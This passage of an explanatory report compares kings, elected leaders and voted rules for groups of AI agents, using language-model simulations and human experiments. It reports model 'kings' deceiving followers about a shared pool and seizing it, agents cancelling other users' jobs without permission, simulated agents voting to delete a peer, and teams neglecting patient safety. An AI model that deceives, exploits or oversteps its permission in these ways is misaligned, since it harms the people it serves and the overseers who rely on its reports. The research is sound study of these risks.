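| The king's plan | King's total earnings | Each peasant's total earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take $15 in all 12 rounds | $240 | $240 |
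| Take all $75 in the first round | $25 | $5 |
| Take $15 for 11 rounds, then all $75 | $245 | $225 |

Seizing the pool pays only in the last round, and even slight overuse in the round before loses money. A king who takes an extra $3 in round 11 gains 25 cents immediately, but this leaves the pool $6 smaller in round 12 and reduces the value of the final seizure by $2.

So a selfish king who plans ahead, and whose peasants keep taking $15, would look fully cooperative for 11 rounds. GPT-4o's kings came close to this. In the runs that Borah examined, they took about $15 in round 11 and about $75 in round 12, reasoning that there was no longer any regrowth to protect.

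An early collapse needs another explanation, because it leaves the king far poorer too.

#### How often the pool survived

Most groups with kings collapsed early. The next table shows, for each of the six models in the main experiment, the share of runs in which the pool survived all 12 rounds. Each figure comes from only five runs.

| Model | Equal power | Boss | King | King who may misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
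| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah also tested five other models. When the agents had equal power, all five preserved the pool in every run. With a boss, four still did. With a king, Gemini 3.1 Flash preserved it in every run and DeepSeek-V3.2 in three of five, while Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1 and Gemma 3 27B never did. When the king could misreport the pool, DeepSeek again preserved it in three of five runs, and the other four models never did.

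Across all eleven models, survival rates fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king who could misreport. Each fall is a percentage of the model's own survival rate under equal power.

None of the eleven models is a leading one in late 2026, and the more capable models didn't consistently do better. GPT-5's kings destroyed pools that the older GPT-4o's kings preserved. Newer models aren't clearly safer with power either, since GPT-6 Sol exploited its followers more often than the smaller GPT-6 Luna in the cost-sharing simulation by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues.

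Borah repeated the king game with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini under neutral names such as "Agent D" to check whether the models were acting out stories about greedy kings. The results were almost the same, so the power itself probably mattered more than the title.

#### Human and model kings

Human kings in the original experiment took about $48 on average, which was $18.16 beyond the first $30. Borah mistakenly gives $18.16 as their total take and concludes that GPT-4o, which took $17.40 in the first round, behaved most like people. The next table uses the $48 figure and calculates each king's share from the averages.

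| King | Pool when the king moved | Taken by the king | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | $70 | $48 | 69% |
| GPT-4o | $84 | $17 | 21% |
| o3 | $61 | $13 | 21% |
| GPT-5 | $73 | $26 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $39 | $29 | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $75 | $60 | 80% |
| GPT-4o-mini | $76 | $73 | 96% |

Four of the six models took less in dollars than the human kings did, and three took a much smaller share. This doesn't show that those models are more generous than people, because the human kings were playing their only round, while the model kings had 11 more to come. In its last round, GPT-4o took more than the average human king.

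### Why the pools collapsed

The models mostly understood the game. Borah gave the six main models separate tests of 50 questions each. All six calculated the pool's regrowth almost perfectly, and all chose the sustainable strategy over seizing resources immediately in 92–96% of questions about earnings over several rounds. GPT-4o-mini scored 100% on choosing a sustainable amount to take, yet its pools collapsed in the first round when it was king. The o4-mini model identified every false announcement in a lie-detection test, but its groups with lying kings lasted only 1.2 rounds on average.

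Across the eleven models, pools collapsed sooner when the leader took a larger share of what the others had left in the pool. The correlation was −0.86, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. This is partly automatic, because a leader who takes everything ends the game. In some cases, the leader was also not the only one to blame, which the correlation doesn't show.

The king caused GPT-4o-mini's failures. In one run, the peasants left $78 in the pool, and the king considered only what it could earn that round. It took $72 and earned $25.50, leaving $6, which was too little for the pool to survive, so the king lost the 11 remaining rounds. Taking $18 would have earned it $21, only $4.50 less, and restored the pool to $120.

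Peasants played by o3 and o4-mini, and often those played by GPT-5, acted first. They reasoned that anything they left "will almost certainly be taken by the king", so they should take the maximum themselves. A peasant that expects this is right to take $30, because it earns a third of what it takes and nothing from the pool. If all three peasants think this way, the king is left with only $30, and nobody can earn much more than $10.

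That fear could be self-fulfilling. On average, o3's kings took only about a fifth of the available money in the first round, but o3's peasants had already taken about $20 each, almost all of the $60 that a full pool can sustain. With o4-mini, the peasants took about $27 each and left $39. Even if the king had then taken nothing, the pool would have grown back to only $78, not enough for the peasants to take $81 again.

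Llama's agents meant to cooperate but didn't adjust enough as the pool shrank. In one run the peasants took a sensible $15 each, and the king took $60. The remaining $15 grew back to $30, from which the whole group could safely take only $15. The peasants then settled on $9 each, which sounded moderate but totaled $27, and the pool collapsed.

Kings in the six main models misreported the size of the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, although their instructions allowed false announcements. Most understated it, which encouraged the peasants to take less and left more for the king. Compared with honest reporting by an equally powerful king, lying had no statistically significant effect on how long the pool lasted, despite a difference in the averages, but it made earnings less equal and increased the king's share. A leader who controls information may therefore exploit a group without visibly ruining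 it.

### More power, more self-dealing

Each version of the king game gave its ruler a fixed amount of power. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) varied the amount to see whether people with more power behaved worse. The first study randomly appointed 162 of 478 students at a Swiss university as leaders. Each leader decided once how to divide money with followers, who sat in the same room but did not know who their leader was.

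The default option paid the leader slightly more than each follower. Another option divided the points more equally but gave the leader slightly less. In a third, selfish option, the followers together lost 6 points for every 5 the leader gained. Leaders with more discretion had a fourth option that was selfish on a larger scale. Some leaders had one follower and others had three.

The probability that a leader chose a selfish option was as follows.

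| | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

A second study followed leaders over time. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked the participants what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% chose the selfish option, and the researchers told everyone the result. Then 168 people served as leaders for three stages of five decisions each. Most kept one follower and three options throughout, but 72 gained two more followers in the second stage and the very selfish option in the third.

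The fairest comparison leaves out the few leaders who had endorsed selfishness at the start. Among the rest, 47% of low-power leaders never made a selfish decision in the last two stages, compared with 19% of high-power leaders. In the model Bendahan and colleagues fitted to the data, the chance that a high-power leader chose selfishly in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% in the first stage, before these leaders had gained any extra power, to 39% in the third. For low-power leaders, it stayed at around 14%.

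Leaders who scored higher on a personality test of honesty made fewer selfish decisions at first, but honesty did not significantly weaken the effect of gaining power. Electing honest leaders would therefore give a group better leaders at the start, but they could still get worse. The effect of power was also stronger in leaders with higher testosterone, a finding with no obvious counterpart in a language model.

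In these studies, "power" meant having either more options or more followers. The fourth option raised the possible gain from 50 points to 150, so it was a bigger temptation. Extra followers didn't increase the gain, but they divided the loss among more people. When a leader gained 50 points, a single follower lost 60, while three followers lost 20 each. Leaders may have found it easier to take a little from several people than a lot from one. Both kinds of power would matter for an AI leader with hundreds of agents under it, since it could gain a great deal while each agent lost only a little.

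The reasoning that language models wrote before their decisions in SovSim shifted in a similar way. Two people read samples and judged whether the agent was thinking about the group or only about itself. They classed 80% of GPT-5's samples as cooperative when it was a boss, 25% when it was a king, and none when it was a king who could misreport the pool. There were only about ten samples for each role, but they all came from the same model, and the main difference between the roles was the powers it had.

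### Nobody elected these rulers

Supporters of elections can reasonably reply that these experiments show how leaders behave without elections. The kings and bosses had not won a vote, the Swiss leaders were appointed at random, and no group could remove its ruler. In the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, allocators who faced a new vote every round usually used their sweeping power fairly.

A king could take from the pool but couldn't limit anyone else's take, punish overuse or organise a plan. The experiments therefore measure the harms of authority without the main benefit that Hobbes expected from it. Ten of the eleven models in SovSim already preserved the pool in every run where agents had equal power, so a leader could not have improved their survival rate. In AgentElect, where leaderless groups often emptied their lake, an elected leader usually helped.

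The reply is weaker against a sudden, irreversible decision, because a vote can remove a leader only after the damage is done. GPT-4o-mini's kings destroyed the pool in the first round. The prospect of re-election probably wouldn't have stopped them, since they overlooked even the strong selfish reason they already had to preserve the pool, which was worth $20 a round.

Voters might not have found a better king either, because all four agents in a SovSim group were copies of the same model and would probably have ruled in much the same way. Voters also might not have been able to predict how an agent would rule from its earlier behaviour. GPT-4o-mini agents never took more than their fair share of what the pool could sustain when they were peasants in the king game, but the same model took 96% of what was left when it was king. Elections are more useful when the candidates differ, as they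 did in AgentElect.

The argument still supports limiting how much any leader can take. Among the six main models, pools lasted 8.2 rounds on average with a boss and 4.5 with a king, although the only difference was the $30 limit on what a boss could take. GPT-5's pools survived all 12 rounds with a boss and only 3.8 with a king. The limit gives the other agents time to respond, whereas a king can take everything and leave nothing to restore. If three workers take $15 each and a boss takes $30, the pool falls from $120 to $90 in the next round, and the group can restore it by taking no more than $30 in total for one round.

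A limit does not guarantee fairness. GPT-5's bosses took about $30 in every round, and the workers compensated by taking only about $9 each. The pool stayed full, but at those amounts a boss earned $25.75 a round and each worker $18.75. Had all four taken $15, each would have earned $20. Elections can correct this kind of exploitation more easily than a king's seizure, because the losses are gradual and the pool survives. Three workers with votes could replace the boss with one who takes $15. If the workers also took $15 each, they would each earn $1.25 more a round.

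## The case for voting on rules instead of choosing a ruler

No agent in SovSim could waive the $30 limit on bosses. Supporters of voting on rules want limits of that kind for every member, along with a way to check catches and a fixed penalty, so that no member decides whom to punish or how severely.

In the four-agent game with a doubled pot, an agent gains half a token for each token it withholds. If the group votes for an automatic fine of 0.6 tokens per token withheld, an agent that keeps all 20 gains 10 tokens but pays 12 in fines, so it ends up with 2 fewer tokens than if it had contributed them all.

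| | It contributes 20 | It keeps 20 and pays the fine |
|---|---|---|
| The other three contribute | 40 | 38 |
| The other three keep their tokens | 10 | 8 |

Contributing is now the better choice in both rows. Even four selfish agents have a reason to vote for the fine, because each ends up with 40 tokens if it passes and 20 if it doesn't, and they can adopt it without trusting any one agent with power.

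The four firms' agents could similarly agree to take turns maintaining their shared database, one week in four each, and have the server stop responding to any agent that misses its turn.

### Commons that lasted

The best-known argument for this view comes from Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which draws on shared resources that had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 barred citizens from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. The long-lived commons tended to have rules that users helped make, monitors who were users or answered to them, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences.

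These communities still had officials. Törbel's cattle owners elected theirs at a yearly meeting, and an official who fined people for sending too many cows kept half of the money. But the rule determined who owed a fine, so the official had far less room for self-dealing than a SovSim king did.

Case histories can't easily show that these commons survived because of their rules, since the communities also differed from failed ones in other ways. Experiments can separate the effect of the rules from the effects of those other differences.

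### Groups that chose their own sanctions

In 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between two groups in each round of a public goods game. Only one group allowed its members to pay to reward or punish each other. Participants at first preferred the group without sanctions, but by the end 92.9% had chosen the one with them. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) reports an average contribution of 18.3 out of 20 tokens in that experiment. Neither group had a leader, so people can come to prefer enforcement and make it work without one.

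Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl (2009) gave groups a more formal option. People could join a body that punished any member who failed to contribute fully, but it took effect only if everyone who joined agreed. Those who stayed out still shared in the pot. Most of the bodies that took effect included the whole group, because people were reluctant to bind themselves while others free-rode. Groups in Hamman and colleagues' second experiment had the same problem with joining an elected allocator, so voting on rules does not remove it.

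Thomas Markussen, Louis Putterman and Jean-Robert Tyran (2014) had groups choose by vote among a formal scheme with set fines, informal punishment by individual members, and no sanctions. Groups often voted for informal punishment and used it successfully, and they were less likely to choose the formal scheme when it cost more to run.

### Voting on a rule or voting for a leader

None of those experiments compared a voted rule with an elected leader. Gatiso and Vollan (2017) made that comparison in *Democracy and cooperation in commons management*, with 85 users of community forests in Ethiopia, divided into 17 groups of five.

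Each group began with 101 imaginary trees. In each of ten rounds, members privately cut up to ten trees each, and the remaining forest grew by 10%. A tree was worth half a birr to the person who cut it, and at the end the members shared the value of the trees still standing. If everyone cut as much as possible, the forest was gone after three rounds and each person earned about 10 birr. If everyone cut two trees a round, each earned about 18.

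The groups then played again with a new forest, and the researchers told everyone that cutting two trees each was best for the group. The only formal decision was whether to fine anyone who cut more than two. Five groups elected a leader to decide, and three had a leader drawn by lot. Four groups voted on the fine directly. In the last five, the researchers adopted or rejected the fine at random.

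| Who decided on the fine | Groups | Change in harvest from the first game | Decisions within the two-tree limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An elected leader | 5 | down 39% | 68% |
| The members, by vote | 4 | down 38.7% | 65% |
| A leader drawn by lot | 3 | up 16% | 45% |
| The researchers, at random | 5 | up | 55% |

Harvest here means the trees a person cut as a share of the maximum allowed. The 16% rise was not statistically significant, but the other three changes were.

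Voting on the rule thus worked as well as electing someone to decide on it, and both worked much better than having the decision imposed. But with only nine groups in the two voting conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between them.

The fine itself seems to have mattered little. Each round, the researchers checked one member in five and fined them twice the value of any excess trees. An extra tree therefore brought in 0.50 birr and cost an average of 0.20 in fines, so cutting it was still profitable. Groups that voted for the fine did no better than groups that rejected it. Gatiso and Vollan conclude that taking part in the decision made people more willing to keep to the limit.

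A related experiment in Ethiopia supports the same conclusion. *Resource scarcity, and democratic elections in commons dilemmas* (Gatiso, Vollan and Nuppenau, 2015) found that imposed sanctions weakened people's own motivation to cooperate when the forest was plentiful but not when it was scarce. Elections increased cooperation in both cases.

This result supports voting on rules over electing leaders less strongly than it first appears. The elected leaders made one decision, about a fine that the researchers had designed, and then harvested under the same limits as everyone else. They couldn't choose whom to fine or take a larger share. The experiment shows that members can make such a decision themselves without losing anything, but not how a voted rule compares with a leader as powerful as the allocators in the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, who could order everyone to contribute.

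### One punisher or many

If members punish each other, some of them will punish the wrong people. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, tested whether a single punisher would do better. They put 240 students into 48 groups of five for 30 rounds. Four members of each group could each contribute up to 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, including the fifth, who could not contribute.

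In half of the groups, the four contributors could punish each other. In the other half, only the fifth member could. The researchers picked that person at random, which rules out any effect of an election. Each punishment point took three tokens from its target and had the same total cost to the group in both versions.

When everyone saw accurate records of contributions, most people gave close to the full 20 tokens no matter who did the punishing, so a single punisher had little room to raise contributions further. But when members punished each other, they also punished some who had contributed more than average. Single punishers showed no such pattern, perhaps because they didn't contribute themselves, so a generous member couldn't make them look bad and they had no feuds to settle.

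Other groups saw records that were wrong a quarter or half of the time, which lowered contributions under both systems in the long run. When a quarter of the records were wrong, groups whose members could punish each other punished much more in the first 15 rounds than groups with a single punisher, and contributed more in the last 15. The extra punishment offset the gain from higher contributions, so both kinds of group ended about equally well off.

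A fixed rule could also protect generous members, since it would fine only people who contribute too little, but it depends entirely on the records. Suppose these groups had instead adopted an automatic fine for anyone whose recorded contribution was below 20. In their game, a member who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12. An incorrect record shows one of the ten other possible amounts at random, so a full contributor with an incorrect record would always be fined, while a complete free-rider with one would escape the fine only one time in ten. The fine needed to deter free-riding therefore depends on how accurate the records are.

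| Share of records that are correct | Fine needed (tokens) | How often a full contributor pays it | Full contributor's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 | never | 32 |
| 75% | 16.6 | 25% of rounds | 27.9 |
| 50% | 26.7 | 50% of rounds | 18.7 |

If nobody contributed and there was no fine, each member would keep 20 tokens. If three-quarters of the records are correct, the rule is still worth having, although in most rounds it would fine at least one of four innocent members. If half are correct, the rule leaves members worse off than having no rule, unless the fines go back to the group. A human or AI judge could look into doubtful cases, but the group would then be relying on someone's discretion again.

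### Language models that may choose sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues adapted the 2006 experiment for language models in a simulation called SanctSim. Seven copies of one model play for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent picks the group with sanctions or the group without, decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute, and shares in its own group's pot, which the program multiplies by 1.6. In the group with sanctions, agents can spend another 20 tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent either adds one token to another agent's holding or removes three from it.

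An agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everyone contributed fully and nobody punished, and 40 if nobody contributed or punished. In the next table, free-riding means contributing five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Free-riding | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
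| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the other models, but only some free-rode often. The o1-mini agents usually chose the group without sanctions, where one wrote that "the optimal strategy to maximize personal gain in this setting is to free-ride." At medium effort, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode, but contributed only about half its tokens.

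All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini had only one run each, so the table is a poor guide to how current models would behave. It does show two ways leaderless enforcement can fail.

In SanctSim, agents don't vote on a rule for everyone, so an agent that dislikes fines can avoid them by joining the other group. A binding vote would remove that option.

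Punishment can also leave a group worse off. Given what they contributed, the high-effort o3-mini agents would have earned about 47.5 tokens a round if nobody had punished anyone. They earned 37, less than if they had all kept their tokens and punished no one. GPT-4o's agents earned the most of any model, although they contributed less than Llama's, because they used only rewards, which move tokens between agents without destroying any. Human participants in the 2006 experiment gave 1.66 punishments for each reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments. The losses from punishment are an argument for a set penalty, which members can make no larger than deterrence requires.

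### Language models that vote on rules

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), language-model agents write their own rules for fishing a shared lake. In each round, agents decide how hard to fish and whether to punish another agent at a loss to themselves. Each then proposes a rule in ordinary language, and the group votes on the proposals. Every agent receives the winning rule and judges for itself whether the others are following it. The agents don't know the formulas that determine their catch and the regrowth of the fish, and an agent that catches too little starves. A run ends when the fish stock collapses, an agent starves or 50 rounds have passed.

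To see what made the groups last, Gupta and colleagues removed parts of the simulation for three models. Groups that had no vote and could not learn from each other's results lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Learning from others without a vote raised this only to 17.6 rounds. Groups that voted but could not learn from others lasted 27.1 rounds, and those whose agents started with selfish instructions lasted 38.2. One likely reason is that agents who can see each other's results copy whoever has just caught the most, which spreads overfishing, whereas a shared rule gives them all the same target.

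The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, GPT-4o's groups lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. Groups can also vote for bad rules. When fish were plentiful, some smaller models that started out altruistic caught so little that agents starved.

These results show that an agreed rule helps, but not that a penalty for breaking it does. When Gupta and colleagues switched off punishment partway through some runs, the stock collapsed sooner, but the agents in those runs were simple programs with fixed formulas. None of the groups had a leader, so the simulation can't show whether voting on rules is better than electing a leader.

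### Who enforces the rule?

Voting on rules doesn't ensure that agents follow them. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) gave five simulated towns of ten agents the same written rules against theft, violence, arson and deception, and ran them for 15 days. The agents could propose new rules and vote on them in a town hall. The Claude Sonnet 4.6 town recorded no crimes. In the Gemini 3 Flash town, agents voted regularly, yet crimes mounted steadily until the end. All ten agents in the Grok 4.1 Fast town were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents made proposals but never voted on them, and none of them survived.

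In another town, which mixed the four models, the town hall recorded that a proposal to create a new agent had been implemented. Surviving agents wrote the new agent a welcome letter, but the agent never appeared.

Human groups also need people to enforce their rules. In *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, Rustagi traces the success of forest rules in Ethiopia to civic-minded members who deterred free-riders by enforcing the rules. Without such members, a group may vote for a good rule that nobody enforces.

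Software can make it impossible for AI agents to break a rule, an option that villagers lack. In Emergence World, the program blocks any attempt to vote outside the town hall, whatever the agent writes. The ban on arson, however, was only text, so agents could still set fires. For a group of agents with a ten-ton catch limit, the program could enforce the limit by rejecting any request for an eleventh ton.

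Somebody still has to write that code and handle cases it doesn't cover. If an agent misses its week of upkeep because the server was down, someone has to decide whether it broke the rule. A fixed limit can also become wrong as conditions change. In AgentElect, where the fish stock sometimes doesn't grow at all, eight agents with a quota of 6 tons each would cut a full lake from 100 tons to 52 in one such month and to 4 in the next. A better rule would limit the catch to a share of the remaining fish, which adjusts without anyone's judgement. But the group has to foresee the problem when it votes, while a leader could respond after the first bad month.

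### Majorities without a leader

A majority can also use a vote on rules to oppress a minority. Agents from three of the four firms could pass a rule that the firm with the most records in the database does all the upkeep. The rule sounds neutral, but they may all know that the fourth firm will always have the most records.

Votes can do more harm than shifting burdens, since in Emergence World a vote can delete an agent. Emergence, the start-up behind it, later ran a second version for 16 days in seven identical worlds and exposed the agents to phishing and false information. The Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報 reported in *AI智能體投票「殺死」同類* (2026) that, in one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

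A single leader could have believed the same false story. A vote protects against such mistakes only if voters check the facts separately. Suppose each of ten agents has a 20% chance of wrongly believing an accusation, and deletion requires seven votes. If they judge independently, the chance of a wrongful deletion is about 0.09%. If they all rely on the same false message, the chance is 20%, the same as with one leader.

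Requiring more than a bare majority also helps prevent exploitation. In the nine-member game by Hamman and colleagues, a bare majority could gain by making only the minority contribute. If a proposal needed seven votes, the seven would gain nothing by exploiting the other two, because they would earn 130 tokens each, 5 fewer than if everyone contributed.

Emergence World already requires 70% approval, which is seven votes when all ten agents attend. But only agents at the town hall can vote, so if four attend, three can pass a proposal. A high threshold can also block useful rules. In the town that mixed four models, agents cast more votes than in any other town, but only around 55% of those votes were in favour, well below the 70% needed to pass a proposal. Some decisions may be safer if agents can't vote on them at all. For example, the program could give agents no way to delete each other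 but still let them vote on catch limits and fines.

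## The case for leaders appointed by people

Someone outside the group has to decide what the agents may vote on. Supporters of appointed leaders want people to decide who leads as well. An elected agent answers to the agents that chose it, but the people the group is supposed to serve have no vote.

Suppose one of the four firms' agents offers to halve everyone's upkeep costs by skipping the database's nightly backups. All the agents have instructions to keep their firms' costs down, so they elect it. It keeps its promise, treats the four agents equally and wins every later election. Then the server fails, and all four firms lose their records. The leader did what the agents elected it to do, but the people who needed the backups had no vote.

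If people appointed the leader, the four firms would choose it together, write down its powers and duties, and keep a way to remove it at any time. The leader could still be an AI agent, but its authority would come from the firms rather than the other agents.

### Serving the voters at everyone else's expense

Human delegates can fail in the same way. In *Providing global public goods* (2014; journal version 2018), Kocher, Tan and Yu put 126 students in Munich into societies of nine, each made up of three groups of three. Each society played a public goods game with one pot for all nine members. Every member had 20 points per round, and contributions to the pot were multiplied by 1.5.

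In eight of the 14 societies, each group elected a delegate every three rounds, and the delegate set the contributions of all three members, including its own. Each point a group contributed earned the society 1.5 points, but only half a point came back to the group. A delegate that cared only about its group's earnings would therefore set all three contributions to zero.

| What the delegates do | Points per member |
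|---|---|
| All three groups contribute everything | 30 each |
| Two groups contribute everything and the third nothing | 20 in the two groups, 40 in the third |
| No group contributes | 20 each |
| Each delegate makes only the other two members contribute everything | 40 for the delegates, 20 for the others |

Most delegates treated their own members fairly. They set equal contributions for all three members in 85.4% of decisions and contributed less than both of the others in only 7.4%. Even so, contributions fell from about 60% of the points at the start to around 35% in the last of the 18 rounds, and averaged 48.3%. Purely selfish delegates, who contributed nothing and made their two fellow members contribute all their points, would have kept contributions at 66.7%.

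The elections contributed to the decline. Delegates whose groups had given more than the others were less likely to be re-elected, and they usually cut their group's contributions in the next round. In the 2018 version, Kocher and colleagues attribute the falling contributions to delegates who cooperated only as much as the other groups did.

This weakens the case for elections, but it doesn't show that they were useless, because societies without delegates contributed only 9.6%. The voters were also people, so human control alone doesn't solve the problem. If each of the four firms appointed its own agent to a committee, the committee could fail just as these delegates did, so someone responsible for the whole system has to appoint the leader.

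Another remedy would be to let everyone affected vote for a single leader. In the experiment by Hamman and colleagues, one allocator elected by all nine members kept contributions above 85%. Such a vote is harder to arrange for AI agents because the people who depend on the database aren't in the group that votes.

#### Delegates under pressure

Voters can also push a delegate into a choice that is bad for the voters. İriş, Lee and Tavoni (2019), in *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game*, tested this with 224 students in South Korea. Four teams each had 120 laboratory dollars a round and, in the simplest rounds, needed to contribute a total of 240. If they fell short, each team had a 55%, 75% or 95% chance, depending on the round, of losing 90% of its remaining money.

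If every team gave 60, each kept 60 for certain. If nobody gave anything and the probability of loss was 95%, a team would keep only about 17 on average.

Some teams had one person. The others had three members, who elected a delegate for the whole session and split the earnings equally. Half of the delegates decided in a separate room. The other half decided with their two teammates sitting behind them, and each teammate sent a written suggestion before every decision.

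Groups of four teams whose delegates were under this pressure gave about 51 dollars less per round than groups of individuals, or about a fifth of the 240-dollar target. Without the pressure, the gap was about 17 dollars, which could have been due to chance.

Delegates tended to follow the lower of the two suggestions. In 93 of 192 decisions, at least one teammate suggested giving nothing, and the delegate gave nothing in 63 of those cases. İriş and colleagues suggest that delegates didn't want to be responsible for wasting their team's money. Neither greed nor fear of losing office explains the pattern, since delegates shared the money equally and never faced another vote. The experiment couldn't separate the effect of the messages from the effect of having teammates in the room.

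An AI leader might give similar weight to the most reluctant of the agents that elected it, but the people overseeing an appointed leader can exert the same kind of pressure. If one of four firms complains about every hour its agent spends on upkeep, the leader may do too little upkeep for all four.

### When safety is nobody's job

Agents can neglect people's interests even when they all have the same goal and none of them gains by shirking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model.

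In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

The test used 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14. Catching 27 of the 28 would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no program could do that and stay within the budget. The agents therefore had to decide how far to exceed the budget to save lives.

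Teams built less safe programs than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. So a model's results on one task did not reliably predict how its teams would behave on another.

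Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the sepsis gap on diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the finished product on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the average gap in the sepsis task from 24 points to 4. In the news task, the gap fell only from 12 to 10, so diffusion of responsibility explains little of the news gap.

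The project manager could either make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, or write a safety document for the whole team. The next table shows the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, across the five models.

| Change to the team | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
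| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Replacing the team with a single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document worked most reliably when combined. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having them review each other's work for safety. This is a reason to give one agent clear authority rather than ask every agent to care about safety.

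The study doesn't show that appointment works better than election, because no team elected its lead. The researchers defined the lead's authority and instructed the manager, itself an AI agent, to give the role to one of the coders. Since all the coders ran on the same model, the choice of coder probably mattered less than the role. An elected lead with the same instructions might have done as well, but agents left to organise themselves might never have created the role.

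Catching more cases improved safety but also meant spending more. The hospital should decide how much to spend on saving a patient, and a safety lead can carry out that decision well only if someone has told it what the hospital wants.

### One agent each, or one for everyone

The coders at least worked for the same client. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people and had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared groups in which each user had a separate agent against a single coordinator that served all the users, across 77 scenarios in four settings and with up to five models.

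The next table gives the results for two Claude models in three of the settings, as a percentage of the best possible outcome. The separate agents could send each other messages.

| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue of software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
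| Urgent clinic appointments | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where agents arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

Larger groups had more trouble with the computing budget. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took some action in groups of four, but only 10% did in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem. They cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so the group may have benefited, but no user had given those agents the right to interfere.

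Paliskara and colleagues then added a leader to the Claude groups, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In their messages, users told their agents to follow the leader's decisions. In some versions only the leader could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Groups with a leader beat leaderless groups in every version and at every size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

With four or eight users, leaders told to rank jobs strictly by value even beat the coordinator. That comparison is unfair because the coordinator had no such instruction. Its request ended, "Do your best for everyone." Part of the leaders' advantage may therefore have come from clearer instructions.

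The four firms' equivalent of a coordinator would be one agent that maintains the database for all of them. This would remove the conflict between agents but not between the firms, and the agent would need instructions about whose needs come first.

### How much should people hand over?

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued about a much larger version of this question, whether people should hand authority to superintelligent AI (AI that far surpasses human intelligence). *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees thought people should do so in many cases. It also quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as favouring this for "life-critical" decisions.

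Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejected the report's account as "absurd" and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

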